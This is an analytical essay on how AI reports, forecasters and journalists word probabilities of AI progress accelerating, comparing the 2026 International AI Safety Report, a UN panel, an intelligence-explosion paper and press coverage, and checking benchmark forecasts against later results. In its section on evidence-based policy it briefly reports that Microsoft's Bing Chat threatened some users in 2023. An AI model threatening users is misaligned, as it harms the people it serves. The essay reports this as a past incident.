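In another passage, Bengio's team wrote that experts disagree about whether automated research "could dramatically accelerate AI progress". The pilot study doesn't quite support that wording. In that study, the typical AI forecasting expert put the chance of a large acceleration at 20%, and the typical superforecaster put it at 8%. Both groups therefore thought it could happen, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

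The IPCC's rule for limited evidence and low agreement is a partial defence for leaving out a probability, since Bengio's team faced roughly those conditions. But the IPCC also accepts probabilities from formal expert surveys, and the team had such a survey, though it was only a pilot.

### "Could", "will" and "likely"

Section 1.3 uses "could" in at least three ways. It says that computing power for training the largest models "could" grow 125-fold by 2030, which is a claim about what chips, energy and data allow. It says that AI systems "could" complete tasks lasting several days by 2030 if the trend continues, which is a calculation. It also says that decades of progress "could" happen in years, which is a possibility of unknown probability. Readers have to work out from the context which meaning applies.

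The calculation also appears in the key information box, with "will" in place of "could". Both versions are conditional on the trend continuing and differ only in how certain they sound.

A few paragraphs after the 125-fold figure, there is a second estimate that training could use roughly 3,000 times more computing power by 2030 if that amount keeps growing fivefold a year. Fivefold annual growth gives a 125-fold increase over three years and a 3,125-fold increase over five, so the two figures may differ only in the number of years counted.

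Elsewhere in the section the authors are more definite:

| Claim | How they express its probability or size |
|---|---|
| Energy shortages won't stop the growth of computing power this decade | "Likely" |
| Chip shortages will stop the largest models from growing at current rates before 2030 | "Unlikely", if investment continues |
| AI models score 75% on hard undergraduate-level maths problems by 2030 | 50% |
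| AI's share of US electricity use at the end of 2030 | 7.4%, in the median forecast |
| Decades of AI progress happen in years | "Could" |
| Progress accelerates dramatically by 2030 | "Plausible" that it "could" |

The wording is firmest for the inputs to AI progress and vaguest for its overall speed. This is partly reasonable, because engineers can count power stations and chip factories, but it makes the assessments least informative on the question with the largest consequences. The last row contains two hedges, so its literal meaning is that it is plausible that an acceleration is possible.

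"Likely" has no fixed range here, either. Bengio's team also uses it for guesses about the present, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. The American readers described earlier took "likely" to mean roughly 40 to 75%. If ministers read the word the same way, some will take the statement that "energy bottlenecks will likely not prevent" growth to mean little better than even odds.

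### The pilot study's missing group

Section 1.3 gives probabilities for acceleration only under the heading "What bottlenecks might slow down progress?". These probabilities don't appear in the box of key information or in the executive summary's paragraph on future progress.

The forecasters in the pilot study estimated the chance of a threefold speed-up, meaning six years of advances in two. After giving the two medians, Bengio and colleagues added that "forecasters' estimates increased to 18%" in scenarios where AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long research projects.

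They didn't specify which forecasters. It can't be the AI forecasting experts, because the estimates are supposed to have increased and 18% is lower than the experts' original 20%. It could be the superforecasters, whose estimate would have more than doubled from 8%, or both groups combined, with a starting figure between 8% and 20%.

If the 18% comes from the superforecasters alone, we can estimate how probable they thought such capable AI systems were. If an acceleration required those systems, 18% of that probability has to equal 8%, so the probability was about 44%. If they also saw a 3% chance of acceleration if such systems were not built, it was about 33%. These estimates are approximate because the medians of separate answers don't have to fit together exactly. If the 18% comes from both groups combined, we can't estimate the probability this way.

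Bengio's team gives only the one conditional figure. The experts' estimate under the same condition would also help explain the disagreement. If it was about 20%, the two groups mostly disagreed about whether AI systems would soon outperform researchers on long projects, which would become clear with time. If it was 50%, they disagreed about what would happen afterwards, which would be much harder to settle in advance.

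Two smaller wording choices also affect the reader's impression. "The next few years" has no end date, so nobody could score the forecast from this description. The authors also write that superforecasters estimated "only" 8%. The word is fair in comparison with 20%, but a chance of about one in twelve isn't small for an event that Bengio's team says would create extreme planning challenges for governments.

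The survey's figures of 8% and 20% apply only to the threefold speed-up. The team calls the OECD's "Progress accelerates" scenario "plausible" but gives no probability for it, and a reader could easily assume the survey's figures cover it too.

### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first comprehensive one is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The members affirm broad agreement with the findings, but none has to endorse every point.

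The panel used three phrases to describe whether AI progress is speeding up now. In the executive summary, it described "rapid, and in some areas accelerating, progress". In the introduction, it wrote that measurements "show accelerating AI capabilities". In the section on AI science, it wrote that improvement has not slowed down and "is potentially accelerating".

The word "potentially" seems unnecessary given the chart below the last phrase, which shows two measures of AI progress speeding up. An index of about 40 AI benchmarks rose by 8.1 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards. Time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months afterwards.

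The panel may have meant that progress on benchmarks was accelerating and that progress in AI capabilities in general might be. The distinction would be sensible, because a system can improve faster on tests than in ordinary work. But the panel didn't explain it, and a minister who reads only the sentence with "potentially" could conclude that nobody has measured a speed-up.

The panel was vaguer about the future. It noted that AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that this creates a feedback loop which "some forecasters expect" will accelerate progress. "Some" could mean two forecasters or most of them. The panel sorted possible trajectories into short, medium and long term but did not say how many years each covers. It gave no probability for the long-term entry, which includes self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration of the technology". That phrase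 is also ambiguous, because exponential growth can continue at a constant percentage rate.

The same panel was much more precise on economics. It reported that the median economist in a large survey expected US productivity to grow by 1.2% a year by 2030, and by 1.9 to 2.0% if AI progress was rapid. The panel could therefore give an overall forecast and a conditional one from the same group of people, which Bengio's team failed to do with the pilot study. The panel may have had no comparable survey on acceleration that it trusted.

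Neither assessment can serve as an independent check on the other, because they share contributors. Besides Bengio, these include the computer scientists Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, who sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the AI report.

### What developers write about themselves

AI companies hold most of the data on whether AI is speeding up AI research. Their published statements mostly describe how much of the work AI systems do now. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) collects several of these statements. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI wrote that it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company". Google wrote that it uses AI in "almost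 all work" of several kinds, "to different degrees depending on the task".

Outsiders can track Anthropic's figure from month to month if the company keeps measuring it the same way. Google's sentence would be true whether AI did a tenth of the work on each task or nine tenths.

None of these statements gives the probability of an acceleration, and even a precise figure for AI's share of the work doesn't translate directly into speed. Suppose the steps of a research project must be done one after another, and AI does 26% of the work instantly. The project then takes 74% of the original time, so research goes about 1.35 times as fast. If AI does 90% of the work, research goes ten times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because companies can also use AI to run research they would otherwise have skipped, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

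Developers also use "could not rule out", which looks like the least informative phrase a consensus panel can sign. Bengio and colleagues reported that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests "could not rule out" that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards when they couldn't show that a model was safe, but a reader still can't tell whether they thought the danger had a 1% or a 60% chance of being real. Readers used to scientific reports, where the phrase often means "very improbable", may not realise that the companies treated it as a reason to act.

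### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances "into months or less". The paper's 22 authors include Bengio, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Six of the 22 had worked on the AI report as chair, adviser or writer.

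These six therefore put their names to two quite different descriptions of the outlook for AI progress within eight months. In February, it was "plausible" that progress could slow, continue or accelerate. In September, the abstract's answer to whether progress could radically accelerate was "Preliminary evidence suggests that it could."

The need to satisfy more than 100 contributors may have softened the February wording. But the evidence also changed after February, when Anthropic's share had not yet begun its rise from 1% to 26%. The texts also differ in purpose, since the AI report makes no policy recommendations, while Chan's group wants governments to act. We can't separate these causes by comparing the texts.

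The September paper is bolder, but its main text gives no probability for an intelligence explosion. It uses many different phrases instead:

| Claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| AI systems will do much more AI research over the next few years | We "should expect" it |
| They will do most of it within a few years | "On track" |
| They will do all of it within a few years | "Possibly"; "should be taken seriously" |
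| They will complete months-long projects by mid-2028 | "Some tentative extrapolations" suggest it |
| Productivity gains are nearing the level that would trigger an explosion | "Likely approaching" |
| A software-driven explosion happens | "Possible"; "could"; "might soon" |

Some of these phrases don't express a probability. Whether a possibility "should be taken seriously" depends on how bad it would be as well as how probable it is. We should take a 2% chance of a plane crash seriously, but not a 2% chance of rain. "Likely approaching" describes the direction of a trend, and productivity can approach a threshold without reaching it.

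Chan's group did explain how good the evidence was for each part of the argument. They considered several things that might stop an explosion:

- **Diminishing returns.** New ideas get harder to find. The authors use a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort, to measure whether the growing AI workforce can outpace this. Above 1, progress speeds up after full automation, and below 1 it fades. Historical data put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The authors warn that the data are limited and the model is stylised.
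- **Computing power.** Researchers need computers for experiments. If experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the available data suggest that software alone can't cause an explosion. Nobody knows whether they do, and the authors call the evidence mixed.
- **Training data.** Internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace after 2028. Developers have partly worked around this in maths and coding, where a computer can check the answers.
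- **Tasks that are hard to automate.** Indirect evidence suggests that these need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough. There are no data on which tasks would remain.
- **Slow processes.** A training run can take three months or more. The authors found no direct evidence on how much this would matter.

This resembles the IPCC's practice of rating evidence before choosing a probability word, and it lets readers see which parts of the argument are weak. The paper then concludes that there is a coherent path to an explosion that is "consistent with the existing evidence". That is a low bar, since three heads in a row are consistent with a two-headed coin, yet most coins that land heads three times are ordinary. Bengio and colleagues used the same phrase in February, writing that current trends were "consistent with continued improvement".

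Small groups of forecasters can be much blunter. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The title sounds far more confident than anything in the September paper, but "looks like" is also a verbal probability and could mean 55% or 90%.

### How the press worded the paper

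Journalists put the September paper's phrases into headlines and summaries, often in another language, and their versions show how easily rephrasing changes a probability. Nobody asked the journalists what number each had in mind, so those numbers are unknown.

The most striking number in the paper is that a year of AI progress at today's pace might take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues attached three conditions to it. AI systems must do all AI research, *r* must stay between 1.2 and 1.9, and no other bottleneck may appear. Even then the speed-up would take about a year and a half to develop. On the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Dong Jing, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, gave several versions of this within one article:

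| Where | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Headline | None, but a year's progress "may" take only five weeks |
| Summary | AI research is fully automated |
| Main conclusion, in bold | AI passes a critical point, and the case is extreme |
| Later explanation | Full automation and a similar *r*, after about 1.5 years |

The last version is close to the original, but someone who reads only the headline gets a prediction with one weak hedge. To see how much the conditions matter, suppose someone gives full automation by 2030 a 40% chance, *r* a 50% chance of staying high enough if that happens, and a 50% chance that no other bottleneck appears if both happen. They should then give the five-week year a 10% chance.

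News coverage can also weaken or drop the condition attached to a warning. The paper ends with the warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Olson's (2026) Axios headline, *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, replaces the intelligence explosion with AI beginning to improve itself. AI systems already help to improve AI, as the paper's own figures show, so a reader could conclude from the headline that the window may be closing now. Stan's (2026) headline for The Next Web, *The window for action may close*, has no condition, though the summary below it explains that automating AI research "could trigger" an explosion.

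Some versions changed who was making the estimate. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary posted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Chan works, says "some experts think" that AI research could be fully automated within the next few years. In the paper, the authors say in their own voice that this possibility should be taken seriously. The summary is clearer about what might happen but vaguer about who expects it. The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), kept "some experts" and added that the explosion remains an uncertain possibility. That is accurate, but "uncertain" could describe a 10% chance or a 90% chance.

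The Israeli news site סרוגים (Srugim), in *'מיליוני חוקרים דיגיטליים'*, made the opposite change. The paper attributes the claim about months-long projects to "some tentative extrapolations". In the Hebrew article, the authors estimate that AI may fully automate such projects in the coming years. Crediting the authors makes the source sound more authoritative, but "may" is weaker than the paper's "will", and "the coming years" is vaguer than "mid-2028". The claim can seem stronger or weaker, depending on which change the reader notices.

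Retelling a Guardian story, the Romanian site HotNews.ro reported in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that the paper's authors call automated AI research the "most likely source" of an intelligence explosion. The paper's introduction makes a milder claim, that software advances "warrant particular attention in the near term". "Most likely" only compares one source with the others. If automated research had a 3% chance of causing an explosion and every other source had a 1% chance, it would still be the most likely source. Someone skimming the article could easily misremember it as saying that scientists think an explosion is likely.

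## Whether AI assessments have understated the pace of progress

The word "plausible" can't be checked against events, but the AI report and the expert surveys around it also contain dated numerical forecasts. As of October 2026, some of these can be checked, and most of those have turned out too low. This doesn't show that anyone softened them, because a forecast can be too low for several innocent reasons.

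### Three hours, about a year early

Bengio and colleagues put the 80% time horizon of leading AI systems at about 30 minutes, up from under 10 minutes a year before. If that horizon kept doubling every seven months, systems would complete projects lasting hours by 2027–2028. Going from 30 minutes to three hours takes about 2.6 doublings (log₂(180 ÷ 30)), or 18 months. The evidence behind the AI report ends in December 2025, so the trend would reach three hours around June 2027.

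On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its running chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The model's 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). This result came 13 months sooner than expected.

Some of this gap comes from the way METR measures. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced METR's suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The new suite raised the estimated 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. Then in March METR corrected a statistical mistake that had made every model's 80% horizon a little too low (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

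METR also doesn't count how many three-hour tasks a model completes. It fits a curve to the model's results on all the tasks and reads the horizon off the curve:

80% time horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours when *β* is 0.6 and 2.1 hours when *β* is 0.8. METR found this sensitivity with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. When METR counted the model's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves could also double the 80% horizons of recent models.

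We can test whether such effects could explain the whole gap by starting from a 30-minute horizon on 1 December 2025 and applying different doubling times. METR calculated the two faster doubling times from models released since 2024. They are for 50% horizons, but METR finds that 80% horizons follow a very similar trend.

| Doubling time | Expected on 8 May 2026 | Three hours reached |
|---|---|---|
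| 7 months (AI report) | 50 minutes | June 2027 |
| 109 days (METR's old suite) | 82 minutes | September 2026 |
| 89 days (METR's new suite) | 103 minutes | July 2026 |
| Measured | 186 minutes | by May 2026 |

The measured horizon was 3.7 times what the AI report's trend implied. A change of curve might account for a factor of two, and the choice of tasks often adds an uncertainty of another factor of two in either direction. For a single model, we therefore can't quite rule out that measurement explains the whole gap, though that would take many errors in the same direction. The 30-minute result may also have been a few months old in December. If it was five months old, the seven-month trend gives 82 minutes in May, still less than half the measured figure.

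### A mathematics forecast for 2030

Bengio and colleagues also reported a forecast about FrontierMath, a set of unpublished, very hard mathematics problems. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave AI models a 50% chance of scoring 55% on its undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030.

The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones for advanced graduate students, and the fourth as research-level mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that an Anthropic model scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. In 2026, AI appears to have passed the level forecast for 2030, on problems mostly harder than the forecast's description suggests.

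But the test changed here too when Epoch AI released a version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 deleted problems in Tiers 1–3, which leaves 295 of the original 300. If right answers to every faulty problem had been marked wrong, a perfect system could have scored only 57% on the old version, so it could not have reached 75%.

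The errors were probably not that severe. In May, Epoch AI's review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, which would put the maximum possible score nearer 67%. A system that solves 87% of valid problems would then have scored between 50% and 58% on the old test. The 55% forecast for 2027 lies inside that range, so AI may have reached it about a year early or fallen just short. AI was still well below the 2030 forecast. If the experts assumed that the problems were sound, they underestimated mathematical ability by about four years, but their forecast of the score itself was at most about a year too slow.

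Other people expected faster progress at the time. In July 2025, bettors on the online prediction market *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath* gave a 57% chance that this would happen by the end of 2026. That was one market on one question, and anyone looking back can find a market that turned out right.

### What the forecasting panels expected

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In the November and December 2025 survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded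 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

A reader commented below that article that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the forecast of 14% amounts to about two. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of 15 problems about one time in 20. But the question was about the best system, and if ten such systems tried independently, the chance that at least one would solve five or more is about 39%. Luck might therefore explain much of this result, although forecasters who considered how small the test was should have allowed for lucky scores.

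In April 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Mythos Preview passed the public's figure in May, before the survey had closed, and came close to the other two.

The same people forecast much slower progress over the longer term. The median expert gave a 50% chance that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

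A 2022 tournament gives a longer record. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, and *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that 38 of the 172 questions have known answers. Four of those answers concern AI.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
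| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The domain experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but both groups underestimated progress. The four results aren't independent, since one improvement in language models could raise all the scores. Forecasters also overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50, and they expected machines to capture at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did.

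Across the tournament, the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend.

### When forecasters expected too much

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI begins to do AI research within about two years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind it, gave a substantial chance that AI would outperform the best human programmers by 2027. Within a month, after others criticised the model, Lifland moved his dates later. The group later graded the scenario and found that progress had been slower than the scenario predicted.

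After overestimating the pace of progress, the AI Futures Project's forecasters underestimated it. Their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had progressed faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Two of them cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the expected dates slightly closer again.

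Forecasts on a blog by the AI safety group Redwood Research followed the same course. After GPT-5 came out, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. In 2026, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported that several new models had exceeded expectations, including Opus 4.6, even though its predecessor had raised them. These forecasters had no consensus to protect, yet they overestimated the pace of AI progress one year and underestimated it the next, which looks more like the difficulty of forecasting uneven progress than a steady bias.

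On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the expected date for "weakly general AI" has moved later. This is evidence against a rush of unexpected progress, but it is weaker than it seems, because such dates move later even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening each year, which makes the odds about even that it happens within 2.4 years. If a year passes without it, the odds are still about even for the next 2.4 years, so her expected date is now a year later.

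Anthropic's findings about its own work are more relevant to AI acceleration. In September 2026 it found no sustained 2x acceleration, though AI was leading about a quarter of its research and development. These findings are compatible, because doing a quarter of the work instantly would speed research up by only about a third. The result doesn't rule out a speed-up of less than 2x, and it covers one company over a fairly short period.

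### Test scores and ordinary work

AI systems can improve faster on tests than in ways people notice. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project would finish much faster. METR also found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

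Bengio and colleagues also argued that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses, and that a hospital may need another three to five years of approvals and training before it can use a system that already matches doctors in research. So an assessment that predicted test scores badly might still predict economic effects well. The reverse could also be true, because tests don't measure performance in uses that nobody has tested.

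Disagreement about what benchmarks mean also affects forecasts of advanced AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* observes that someone can expect advanced AI to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, who argues that advanced AI is decades away, trusts benchmarks less than Lifland does. A higher score than expected should therefore change Lifland's forecast date a lot and Erdil's only a little.

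### Four explanations for a low forecast

| Explanation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Publication lag | The number was right when the authors wrote it, but readers see it months later |
| Old data | The authors extend a long trend and miss that it has recently become steeper |
| High standard of proof | The authors see signs of faster progress but want more evidence before they report it |
| Social caution | The authors believe in faster progress but publish a milder figure to avoid criticism or keep the group together |

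The hypothesis that scientists err on the side of least drama attributes understatement only to a high standard of proof and social caution. Publication lag and old data would also make an assessment too mild whenever progress speeds up, even if its writers had no aversion to drama.

We can estimate how much of the error in the AI report's time horizon these two simpler causes explain. Growth from 30 to 186 minutes is about 2.6 doublings. At the report's own pace, 0.7 of a doubling would have happened between December and May, so lag explains that much. The faster trend that METR measured on its old suite explains another 0.7. The remaining 1.2 doublings, a factor of about 2.3, must come from some mix of changes in method, chance and real surprise. We don't need reticence to explain the error, though it may have contributed.

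It is hard to tell whether an assessment used the slower pace because its data were old or because it applied a high standard of proof. METR's full series covers six years, while the faster pace rests on about two years and few models. A careful author might choose the longer series because it is better established. That choice would be biased only if the same author would have adopted a recent slowdown on equally thin evidence. METR's original time horizon paper of March 2025 had already noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, so signs of a faster pace were available when Bengio's team wrote. But METR also described its measurements over 2025 as "consistent with historical trends", which made a doubling time of seven months a defensible choice.

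The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours on 31 December, up from 1.5 hours on 20 April, implies that the horizon doubles about every seven months, and the superforecasters' 3.5 hours implies nearly the same pace. The respondents were answering a survey and had no joint text to agree on, yet their forecasts matched the AI report's trend. This suggests that the familiar seven-month figure did more to keep forecasts low than the need for consensus did.

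The experts' later forecasts need a different explanation. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 is 1.2 doublings in four years, or more than three years per doubling. Neither lag nor reliance on an old trend explains this, because the old trend is far steeper. Medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly, but this gap is too big for that to matter much. The median expert evidently expected progress to slow sharply, perhaps for good reasons, such as limits on money or computing power. Requiring strong evidence before predicting a surprising future could also produce such a forecast, and we can't tell from the survey data whether it did or whether the forecast was a considered judgement.

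The evidence from the 2022 tournament is also ambiguous. Its participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in clean technology, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Both errors made the future look calmer, which is consistent with the least-drama hypothesis. But forecasters had no obvious reason to find a score on a reading test alarming, and two subjects are too few to establish a pattern.

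Social caution is the hardest explanation to test from outside, because a test would have to compare what authors believe with what they publish, and nobody has published the AI report authors' private estimates. Six contributors later signed bolder wording about an intelligence explosion, which suggests social caution, but new evidence had arrived in the meantime. So far the evidence supports lag and old data fairly well, is consistent with a high standard of proof, and does little to confirm or rule out social caution.

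### Commercial hype

AI companies have a reason to describe progress as fast, since investors and customers pay for fast progress. But Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the vast majority of forecasts by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Hype can explain only indirectly why forecasts were too low. Assessors who have heard many exaggerated claims may discount the next one, even when it is true. They would seem to be applying a high standard of proof, but to the source as much as to the claim.

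Hype can also make measured progress look faster than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a benchmark that OpenAI supports financially. Readers have some protection against hype in this case because Epoch AI, using its own setup, had already measured 88% for a competitor's model. When Opus 4.6 did unusually well on publicly available tasks, METR also calculated its 50% horizon without them, and the estimate fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspected that the model was just good at that type of problem.

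However, companies don't always gain from sounding alarming. A company that wants to avoid regulation benefits if governments believe its products are advancing quickly and that nobody has proved them dangerous.

### How much evidence should a government need?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments can demand too much evidence before they act. They were responding to several people who had called for caution about regulation:

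- The California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and wanted an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".
- Martin Casado, an investor, argued that governments should first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems.
- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called it meaningless to estimate the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".
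- Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors held that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, but Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong, so outsiders couldn't learn from it. Researchers also study harms more when they are easy to measure, and a danger with no precedent leaves no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings.

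Casper and colleagues base their central proposal on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers work, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules, which produce evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the UK had fully adopted one of the 15 by February 2025.

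How likely a danger must be to justify a rule depends on what the rule costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a danger, if real, would do $2 billion of harm. A ban that costs $500 million and prevents all the harm is worth adopting if the danger has more than a 25% chance of being real. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and prevents a tenth of the harm is worth adopting above 5%. Two governments could therefore agree that the probability is 10%, and one could be right to reject the ban while the other is right to adopt the reporting rule.

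Critics can object that reporting rules are a burden and a first step towards harsher ones. Casper and colleagues answer that the large developers have already promised to do much of this voluntarily, and that if reports later lead to stricter rules, it will be because the information persuaded people. Their claim that the downside of registration is practically negligible is less well supported, because they don't estimate what it would cost smaller firms or how well a government would use the data.

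They also point out that industries facing regulation have long asked for more research. They compare a 2024 letter on AI by members of Congress with a doctor's 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate by Fred Singer, who later testified against the faster ban on CFCs. The three sound much alike. But people also ask for more evidence when the evidence really is poor, so the resemblance can't show whether the requests for more evidence on AI are justified. Their complaint that five of Bommasani's co-authors had undisclosed ties to companies is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

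The proposal to let scientists settle such questions collectively has the same problem. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper, would give that role to the largest machine learning conference. Casper and colleagues note that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS in 2023.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection no longer holds for forecasts of test scores, because there are now results to learn from. Those results show that waiting until the median expert expects a capability can mean waiting too long. The objection still holds for forecasts of catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a government can't yet use people's accuracy on mathematics tests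 forecasts to decide whose estimate of disaster to trust.

People from both sides worked on the 2026 AI report. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor were in its writing group, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Its executive summary describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Neither side would dispute this, but it doesn't help a government decide how much evidence is enough.

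## How to word a judgement about AI acceleration

A government can work out how probable an acceleration would have to be before a precaution is worth its cost. If an acceleration would do $50 billion of damage and preparations costing $5 billion would prevent all of it, the preparations are worth their cost when the probability is above 10%, because they cost a tenth of the loss they would prevent.

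| Probability of acceleration | Expected damage prevented | Result after paying for the preparations |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $4 billion | $1 billion worse off |
| 10% | $5 billion | Even |
| 20% | $10 billion | $5 billion better off |
| "Unlikely" (0–33%) | $0 to $16.5 billion | Between $5 billion worse off and $11.5 billion better off |

In the pilot study cited in the AI report, superforecasters gave a median of 8% and AI forecasting experts gave 20%. The government should spend its money if the experts are right, but not if the superforecasters are. The IPCC's "unlikely" covers both figures, and so does "very unlikely" on the American intelligence scale, where it means 5 to 20%. METR (2025), which ran the study with the Forecasting Research Institute, called a threefold speed-up "plausible but unlikely" and then gave the two medians.

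In their executive summary, Bengio and colleagues applied only the first half of that phrase to the possibilities that AI progress slows, continues or accelerates dramatically by 2030. Research on climate and intelligence reports suggests how to rewrite their sentence in steps, though every step has a drawback and most have opponents.

### Define the event

"Accelerate dramatically" needs a measure, a threshold and a date. In the pilot study, METR supplied all three by asking for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Effective compute combines computing power and better algorithms in one number. Its growth from an older model to a newer one is how many times the older model's computing power developers would have needed to match the newer model using the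 older algorithms. If the newer model used twice the computing power, and its algorithms needed half as much for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

An acceleration would have to fit six years of progress into two, which is a very high bar. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute grows about fivefold a year and that algorithms improve about threefold. Together that is 15-fold a year, or about 11 million-fold over six years. But studies are consistent with algorithms improving anywhere from twofold to sixfold a year, which puts the six-year total between 1 million-fold and 729 million-fold. Two people could therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about whether an acceleration had happened.

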